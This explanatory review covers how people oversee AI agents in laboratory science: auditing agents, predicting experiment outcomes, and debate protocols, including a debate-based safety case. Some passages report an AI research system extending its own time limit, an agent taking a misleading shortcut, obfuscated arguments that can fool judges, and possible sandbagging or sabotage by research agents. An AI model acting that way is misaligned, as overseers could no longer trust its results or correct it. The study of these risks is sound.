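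The correction withdraws the claim of scientific novelty but defends most of the identifications, which the critics had largely rejected. Specialists who studied the same finished experiments still disagree about what some of the powders are. Repeating the same measurement would not resolve the cases in which two structures look alike under X-rays. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a 2026 review, still repeats the original claim that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

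### Checking before, during and after a run

Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory to see what oversight of AI agents involves in practice. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), their report for the research institute Data & Society, describes three practices. Post-hoc auditing means reconstructing an agent's actions after it finishes. Real-time monitoring means looking for errors while the agent works. Steering means that people set the agent's task, permissions and limits beforehand. The agents in this laboratory analysed data from existing experiments and did not choose new ones, so the fieldwork bears on experiment selection only indirectly.

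In one task, an audit caught an error that an automatic check would have missed. An agent had to compare the speed of filmed fruit flies when a small light was on and when it was off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's answer fell within the accepted range, but when researchers examined its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer.

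Audits take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An agent's own account of its reasoning is shorter, but Passi and Singh consider it a poor substitute for the record because such accounts can be incomplete or false in ways that are hard to notice.

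People have more to check when an AI system writes whole papers. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* presents a tool that helps them decide what to read first. The paper tests it on 103 papers from FARS, an automated research system that produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. The tool maps the papers by topic, displays their review scores and groups the weaknesses noted in the reviews. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods and too little statistical testing. But an automated service produced the scores and reviews, and about three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6. A paper with a serious error that the service missed could therefore score about the same as acceptable papers. The tool is meant to direct human reviewers, and it does not check whether any paper's claims are true.

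Monitoring during a run can stop an error from spreading if the overseer knows where to look. Ryo, the laboratory's lead researcher on the project, used a plot of a fly's two front legs. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the two lines on the plot should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot doesn't reveal an error that shifts every label by one video frame, because the legs still appear to alternate. An agent can introduce this error when it moves data between a common programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one.

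People who steer an agent still have to decide how much to specify. The biologists compared brief instructions with detailed ones that included steps and helper code. With brief instructions, the agent had to fill in the method itself and sometimes got it wrong. Detailed instructions took a scientist's time to write and could supply so much of the solution that success revealed little about the agent. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the brief version, but the detailed version cost more to run. Anyone who approves a campaign in advance faces the same choice, and extra instructions prevent only the errors that somebody has already thought of.

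### Who caught the errors in an X-ray experiment

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) gives figures on how people and agents divide this work. One scientist directed a team of language-model agents at a powerful X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The team mapped films of tiny rods that arrange themselves in different patterns. A lead agent coordinated four others, one each to run the instrument, analyse the data, set up the choice of measurements and produce plots.

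The language models configured established software, which calculated where to point the beam next by fitting a surrogate model and applying acquisition rules such as upper confidence bound. The scientist decided what the search should look for and changed this during the experiments. The first measurement under a new objective or rule typically came within 22 minutes of the request. Such changes had previously taken hours at this instrument and sometimes had to wait months for the next booking.

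The system kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. An auditing agent later traced who had proposed each idea, who had decided on it, who had introduced each error and who had caught it. A link between two events counted only if at least two of three separate model checks agreed. Luthra and colleagues preferred this to an instrument log alone, citing work on microscope records in which Kalinin and colleagues found that a log of actions was not enough to recover the reasons for them.

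Across three experiments and more than 50 hours, the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but contributed about a fifth of the ideas. When one participant proposed an idea and another decided on it, the scientist made slightly more than half of those decisions. More than one participant was involved in 59% to 68% of the corrections, counting whoever made, noticed or fixed the error.

The scientist's most useful catches often came from looking at plots. In one case, the scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the plotted points stayed on a 0.05-millimetre grid because the setting had never taken effect. An agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. In another case, the scientist noticed that the beam was favouring one arrangement of rods over the one it was supposed to study, which meant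 the software was choosing measurements that served the wrong goal.

Agents also caught human errors, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. In the second experiment, the lead agent had a smaller working memory, which the system had to condense 21 times. The specialist agents caught the most errors made by others in that session, partly by correcting what the lead agent said about the specialists' programs.

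These figures cover only the errors that somebody noticed. An undetected error leaves no correction in the transcript, so the share of all errors that the team caught can't be calculated from them. The audit was also uncertain. Human reviewers confirmed between 62% and 86% of the reconstructed chains of events in the samples they checked. Two models from another company confirmed 79% to 94%, and the main patterns remained when Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains that both models accepted. The study covers only one scientist at one instrument.

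### Should people set goals and leave execution to machines?

Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory-AI project LabOS, compares laboratory AI to a driverless car in which a person chooses the destination. Cong told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that AI should run experiments while scientists set objectives and constraints, manage risks and interpret results. Cong also recommends telling the AI to get human approval for any action not stated in the protocol.

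Some evidence supports this division. GPT-5 designed hundreds of plates with very few serious errors, and the X-ray agents let one scientist run experiments that usually require three experts. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, says quick answers keep scientists engaged and lead them to ask different questions. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people improve the machines and decide what to test next. People also still help run the experiments. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely.

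Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, warn that this arrangement can erode the skills of the people it relies on. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that automating routine work leaves people to handle rare, difficult failures with too little practice. A scientist who no longer runs experiments may gradually lose the ability to tell when one has gone wrong.

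Passi and Singh raise a different objection. Someone who gives an agent a goal also gives it discretion over how to reach that goal, and some of the agent's choices change what the result means. They cite Sakana AI's research system, The AI Scientist, which tried to extend the time limit in its code when its experiments ran over, instead of making the experiments faster. The fruit-fly agent also pursued its goal, but by a method that no biologist in the laboratory would have accepted.

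Cong's proposal partly answers this by having people interpret the results, and the A-Lab dispute supports that choice. But to interpret a result, people need to know how the machines produced it. In the Ginkgo laboratory, some plates incubated for up to 30 hours instead of 20 because the equipment was busy. Anyone comparing yields without knowing this could mistake an effect of the extra time for an effect of the recipe. Smith and colleagues eventually gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times and the record of dispensing errors, and a human interpreter would need them too.

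Luthra and colleagues suggest that software should check routine operations and accept low-risk decisions automatically, while people approve safety-critical actions and decisions that require scientific judgement. The grid error shows why this boundary is hard to draw, since a routine setting determined where the instrument measured, and a person noticed the fault only by looking at the results. Passi and Singh add that overseers need time, training and the authority to stop an agent or demand a rerun. It is harder to tell whether overseers would keep the skill they need. The X-ray study followed a scientist for about 50 hours, which is far too short to show whether someone who had spent years only setting goals would still have noticed the grid error.

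## Can anyone tell in advance whether an experiment is worth running?

The X-ray scientist noticed the grid error by looking at a plot, and the Ginkgo team discovered its two faulty plates after the robots had run them. Someone who has to approve an experiment beforehand has no results to look at and must predict them. Several groups have measured how well people and AI models do this, usually by testing them on finished experiments whose results they had not seen.

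Predicting a result is not quite the same as judging whether the experiment is worth running. They are nearly the same for a laboratory that wants the highest yield, because a good forecast of the yield shows which recipe to try. But a laboratory that wants to learn something may prefer experiments whose results nobody can predict. A yes-or-no test can provide up to 1 bit of information if its result is a toss-up, but at most 0.29 bits on average if a reliable forecaster is 95% sure of the result. So an overseer needs to know both the prediction and how predictable the result is.

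### Knowing when a result is unpredictable

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, April 2026) compared language models with human experts on 405 prediction tasks, half from biology and a quarter each from physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the tasks from papers that appeared after 31 March 2025, so that the results were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each task describes an experiment and asks for its outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a short written answer or a number. Fifteen models did the tasks without web access. A separate group of experts, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields.

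The models got between 14% and 26% of the tasks right, and the experts got about 20%. The experts did worst in chemistry, with 9% right, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

Everyone also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave a rating of 1 and about 80% of the time when they gave a 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and they often reported high confidence in wrong answers.

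Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often they are right. SciPredict tests this only loosely, because a five-point rating isn't a probability, but it finds a very large difference between experts and models. This matters to an overseer because it means people often cannot predict a result but can tell when they cannot. An expert who rates a result as predictable has good grounds to question an AI's contrary forecast or ask why the experiment is needed, while one who rates it as unpredictable knows to look for another reason to approve or refuse the experiment.

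Models were also more accurate on the tasks that experts considered feasible, even though the models' own ratings did not identify those tasks. A person could therefore improve a decision by judging how predictable the result is, even if a model makes the prediction.

This helps with only a minority of experiments. The experts were right about 20% of the time overall and about 5% of the time in their worst category, so at most a fifth of their answers can have been in the category where they were right 80% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues also took the experiments from published papers and did not test whether experts can judge how predictable AI-chosen experiments are.

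Two further results are relevant to how an overseer should question a model. Background facts selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. Models also did worse when Sehwag and colleagues removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. A model may be able to recognise the right outcome in a list but not state it without one, and stating it without a list is closer to what a real proposal requires.

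### Do newer models predict better?

Developers have since replaced the models in *SciPredict*. In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led Scale Labs' *SciPredict* leaderboard with 25.3%, and all the models listed dated from 2025 or earlier. By October, Scale Labs listed GPT-6 Astra and other newer models on many of its tests, but its overview showed no *SciPredict* scores for them. The poor calibration was therefore found in older models, and may or may not apply to current ones.

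*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) gave current models a different test. AI agents had up to eight hours, web access and computing power to rank sets of experiments by their measured outcome, such as 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. The test has 100 tasks from published papers and 16 from unpublished laboratory work, which no model could have seen. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

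Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the published experiments, 0.478, but it completed only 44 of the 100 tasks. Its provider's filter for biological risk blocked the other 56, including every task in medicine, so an overseer would have received no forecast for those. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431. In a typical run, an agent put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

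Accuracy varied greatly with what the experiment measured. In one unpublished series on liquids for batteries, all 13 agents, each a combination of model and software, ranked the liquids' conductivity very well, with scores from 0.89 to 0.95. Their scores for ranking the range of voltages the liquids could withstand ran from −0.55 to 0.07, so some agents were systematically wrong about that property.

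Asking several models may not expose such errors, because the agents' rankings agreed with one another more closely (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared rules of thumb, such as assuming that an outcome rises or falls steadily with some property of the material. GPT-6 Astra also scored no better at its highest thinking setting than at its medium one, though it typically worked almost five times as long.

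These scores may understate how well agents would do on ordinary experiments. Tu and colleagues avoided series with an obvious trend. They also chose most of the published tasks partly for difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in trial runs. They tested only AI agents, so the results don't show whether human experts would have ranked the experiments better.

A forecaster can also be good at identifying how an advance could be made but bad at predicting whether it will happen. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when asked which of four technical approaches would make an advance possible. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time,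 worse than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". Many of the false descriptions were altered versions of true ones, which makes this question harder than predicting whether a planned experiment will work. Still, the gap suggests that an overseer should treat a plausible mechanism as only weak evidence that an experiment will succeed.

### Choosing between ideas in AI research

AI papers often compare several methods on the same tests, so researchers have many comparisons with known winners. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons to test whether language models could predict which of two competing ideas would win on more tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and added a tool that searched earlier papers. This system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585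 pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs. Their majority verdict was right for 48.9% of the pairs, while the fine-tuned system was right for 64.4%. Picking the best researcher on each topic with hindsight raised the human score to 60.0%.

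The system judged seven more pairs correctly than the majority and two more than the best researchers. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgement, so their score is weak evidence of how well a careful review would do. They gave a choice and a reason but no confidence rating, so the study cannot show whether they, like the SciPredict experts, knew which pairs they could judge.

Wen and colleagues showed each pair of ideas to a model twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the pair as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that picked at random each time would score 25%, while one that picked an idea at random once and then repeated that choice would score 50%. A score near 50% therefore doesn't prove that the untuned models had no predictive ability, but it would give an overseer little reason to rely on their choices.

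The test closest to real use involved unpublished ideas, some from people and some from an AI. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. In 21 of 33 cases (63.6%), the system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat an existing method. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

In May 2026, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan reported in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that much smaller models could learn a similar task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. After fine-tuning, a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor picked the winner in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. The scoring rule was the same as Wen's, under which random answers would score 25% on average.

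The small model did worse on unfamiliar material. On newer pairs from outside natural-language processing, its score fell to 45.7%, and the best of the trained variants reached 49.1%. GPT-5 also fell, to 46.0%, so these pairs may be harder. The main test may also have been easier because its training and test ideas came from the same years, so it didn't require forecasting. On a test set supplied by Wen and colleagues, the best variant scored 67.5%, below the 77% of Wen's own system.

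Mule and colleagues also tried to get reasons a person could check. One variant kept its accuracy but stopped giving real reasoning. Another began to give superficial reasons, such as preferring an idea because it was "more recent" when neither description contained a date. A third gave coherent reasons and scored 71.4%, but those reasons may not have determined its forecasts.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues studied a situation closer to the overseer's, because AI models had proposed all the experiments. Models suggested changes to working solutions for eight small machine-learning tasks, then carried them out. Half the time, they were told to suggest a change that looked reasonable but would make the result worse. Five models then forecast the effects of 269 of these changes.

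Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in outcomes, although it underestimated large changes. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, under simple statistical assumptions, running the model's top-ranked idea would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

Accuracy again depended on the task. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in detecting abusive comments, but 39% in identifying dog breeds. In the dog task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change meant to worsen performance, and Opus 5.5 agreed that it would, but the change produced a sizeable improvement. More generally, how reliably proposals had their intended effect varied by model. When asked for improvements, Claude Fable 5.1 delivered one 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62%, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, 52%.

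Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the measured effects may be noise. Every run also had to finish within 15 minutes, but an overseer at an AI company would most want forecasts for training runs that take weeks.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well reviewers can judge a research idea from a written proposal. In an earlier study, experts had preferred an AI's ideas for natural-language research to people's, without knowing which were which. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned these ideas to 43 researchers, who carried out 19 ideas from people and 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

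The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. They worked for 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
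|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments were run, but lower on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, though it is less certain that they ended up worse. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, the final differences were small enough to be due to chance.

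Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded, and scored it on that basis. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed problems that were not apparent in the proposals, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements.

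The AI ideas were appealing partly because their plans were ambitious. Six of the plans called for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions, so these changes explain only a small part of the fall.

The weak link between the two sets of scores may matter more to an overseer than the averages. In most cases, a proposal's score was a poor predictor of the finished project's score. Among the AI ideas, the ones reviewers had found most exciting tended to be somewhat less exciting once complete, so a committee that approved the most exciting AI proposals would have chosen badly from this group.

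The study is limited in that it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, and tested only ideas about prompting language models. Of the 66 researchers who started, 43 finished, and most of the others dropped out for personal reasons. Different people reviewed the ideas before and after the experiments, although Si and colleagues drew them from similar groups and gave them similar forms. Newer models may write proposals that hold up better when tested, but they may also write them more persuasively.

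### Checking a forecaster that knows more than the overseer

A forecaster that predicts results better than the overseer could help choose experiments, and there is some evidence that this works. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had language models decide which of an AI research agent's many candidate solutions to run. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the models could run small pilot experiments before deciding.

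The overseer cannot check such a forecast by making a better one, so they have to rely on the forecaster's record on past experiments. That record can mislead in several ways.

The forecaster may remember results instead of predicting them. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to forecast which late-stage cancer trials would be completed, rating a completed trial as more likely to finish than an uncompleted one about 92% of the time. But *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) points out that every trial in the test had reached its main completion date before the model's training data ended, and the model reported recognising many of them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models the plans that economists registered before their studies and using only results released after the models' training data ended.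 This kind of test requires waiting for the results, and developers may have released a newer model by then.

Even an accurate record of past forecasts may not apply to the next experiment. Anyone who had checked the battery forecasts on conductivity would have had strong reason to trust them on voltage, where they were useless. Similarly, a laboratory could have adopted Mule's small model because of its 77% result, then used it on a newer kind of problem where that result might not hold. The experiments an overseer most needs help with are often unlike earlier ones, so the record is least informative about them.

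The forecaster also influences which results exist. If a laboratory follows its advice not to run an experiment, nobody learns whether the advice was wrong. Bansal and colleagues ran the ideas whatever the forecast, so they could count the good ones that their forecasters had dismissed. A laboratory that uses forecasts to save money has a reason to skip the ideas its forecaster dismisses.

A forecaster also ranks only the proposals it receives. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave language models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for new ideas. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. They did not test whether the ideas worked. But if an AI writes all the proposals, even a perfect forecaster may be choosing from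 a narrow range.

Expert judgements of predictability can help somewhat. In SciPredict, the models did better on experiments whose results experts considered predictable, so an overseer could give more weight to a forecast when a specialist makes that judgement. But the most valuable experiments for a laboratory that wants to learn are often those a specialist would call unpredictable, and both the experts and the models in SciPredict did worst on these.

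When mistakes do little harm, a laboratory can use a forecaster of uncertain accuracy and build its track record from the results of each experiment. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Bansal et al., 2026) reports that records of past experiments also made models' forecasts more accurate. The forecasts in these studies concerned yields, test scores and other research results rather than harm, and building a similar record for forecasts of harm would require running the dangerous experiments that an overseer is trying to prevent.

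## Can debate help a judge who cannot test the hypothesis?

An overseer who cannot predict an experiment's result has little basis for judging an AI's forecast except the AI's past record. Debate adds a second AI that argues against the first one's case while the overseer judges the exchange. The second AI comes up with the objections, but the overseer still has to recognise which ones are good.

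### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent for winning.

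Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one agent has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, rather than a full list of arguments about holidays. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go. A novice can't evaluate a professional's opening move, but can count the score at the end of a game between professionals, and the score is evidence about the moves.

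In the yeast laboratory, one AI might propose the amino-acid test. The other might object that the incubator was too warm on three nights, which makes a false positive likely. The judge can check the incubator log for those temperatures without knowing why the yeast grows slowly.

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend a false story wherever the opponent chooses to attack it, and the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy for both agents. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

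They also proved a result about ideal debaters, in which the judge is a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one AI gives it an answer to check, it can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. With two ideal debaters and enough turns, it can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with similarly limited memory, however long the calculation takes.

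Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below one million. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total, so at least one of them is also false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds only one number remains. The judge can expose the false total by checking the addition and testing whether that one number is prime.

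Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a judge, an image classifier that saw only the few pixels they revealed. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify their values. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Real debaters, unlike perfect ones, have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that under the original framework an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. It presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains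 that these protocols require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, so they lose the advantage of examining only one small part of it.

If the debaters keep that advantage but have limited computing power, the prime-number debate can go wrong. Suppose Bob has seen the correct total in a reliable table and knows that Alice's is false, but has no time to count either half. Bob can only guess which half to challenge, and if the guess is wrong, Alice wins. Alice has made an obfuscated argument, which has a false conclusion and a flaw somewhere in its many subclaims that neither debater can find. Such arguments arose without prompting in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. An AI could make one in favor of an experiment by relying on hundreds of simulated steps, one of which is wrong.

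Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate repeats these steps on that subclaim until it reaches a question a person can judge. If Alice's argument is obfuscated, Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so can't reliably pick out a wrong probability. When neither side can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

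Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a suitable argument can always win. They also proved that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover and needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover.

A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 subclaims to be true. If exactly one is always false, and each is equally likely to be that one, then every subclaim is 99% likely but the conclusion is certain to be false. Bob can therefore defeat the argument by rating every subclaim at 99%, even if all 100 are true. Each rating is then only one percentage point too low, so Alice has little to attack.

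The protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind, so it rejects both. In theory this makes it less useful but not less safe, since an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments. The loss of usefulness could be large in research, where a plan often works only if every step does. For example, a drug must enter the cell, bind to the right protein and stay active long enough to measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for imprecise human judgements, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many rough estimates being exactly right. An honest prover also needs to find only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist.

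An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which came from the way it defined stability. Three of the authors found the error and repaired the proof with a new definition.

### A safety case for an AI research agent

In May 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for the AI research agent described earlier, which works in a sealed data centre and sends back a paper. Its tasks would take a person 5 to 15 days. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked data or a misleading experiment. Their argument rests on four claims:

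1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small once the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that share of wrong answers.

The fourth claim relies on Christiano's low-stakes setting and a limit on total losses (the regret bound).

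The sketch comes unusually close to the problem of experiment selection. Buhl and colleagues would have the AI systems debate the agent's individual actions, including whether an action is the right next step for answering the research question. They would also hold repeated debates about the final paper, some about whether it is informative, and use the paper only if it passed every debate.

They restrict the agent to conceptual and empirical questions and exclude value judgements, because they want questions on which people have less systematic bias. This leaves out part of the overseer's problem. Whether an experiment will distinguish two hypotheses is an empirical question, but whether the answer is worth a week of a laboratory's time depends partly on the laboratory's priorities.

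Several of the claims lack evidence. An agent might avoid certain strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out. Random mistakes by human judges should average out over many debates, but the agent would learn to exploit a mistake that most people share. A debater could also use a word in two senses in different parts of an argument. Prover-estimator debate might miss this, because people judge only the small questions at the end.

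Some knowledge may be impossible to express as arguments, and this is the gap most relevant to choosing experiments. A researcher who has seen hundreds of projects may sense that one will fail without being able to say why. Buhl and colleagues suspect that research taste and research plans are especially hard to defend by step-by-step deduction. An AI with good instincts about experiments might therefore be unable to win a debate about them.

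They do not consider the argument strong with current techniques, but they are hopeful about improving it for low-stakes work. In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims both fail, because retraining could come too late.

### How well do judges do in practice?

Many of the encouraging early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, so the debaters could help by quoting it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, notes that without such hidden information, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly. An overseer in a laboratory may well have the same records as the AI and lack only the skill to interpret them, so the experiments without hidden information are more relevant.

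*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested that situation. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic present. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

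| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The changes of about one point or less could easily be due to chance. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's approval rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving an incorrect solution is the kind of error an overseer most wants to avoid.

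Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the failed ones. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections rather than just summarise them. In the two pairings that failed, judges checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit with less computation. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis. They name scientific experiment design as an area where answers are harder to verify, but they did not test whether the result carries over to such areas.

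People may make better judges than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments with 507 people in October 2026. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

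Debate helped people correct themselves, raising the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, though individual readers still chose the wrong statement about four times in ten. Groups that used weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. When a single AI argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, the share of correct choices went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

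AI judges gained little in most settings. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help either. In panels of similar models, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer, even when the correct minority was more confident. These results give little support for replacing a laboratory's human judge with a panel of cheap models to keep up with the pace of experiments.

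A judge's trust in the AI can also undermine debate. In *Confirmation bias* (July 2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told participants that a model was right most of the time, which is roughly what an overseer of a successful laboratory AI would believe. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly. In the first study, some of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it, and the others went straight to the chat. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

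In the second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Neither study used a full debate between opponents, but both suggest that giving an overseer more time and material can increase confidence without improving judgement.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap in ability between the AI and its overseer grows. They measured ability in Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score,

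expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

A player rated 1,400 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, against one rated 1,200. If there are no draws, that means winning about three games in four. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 0.91.

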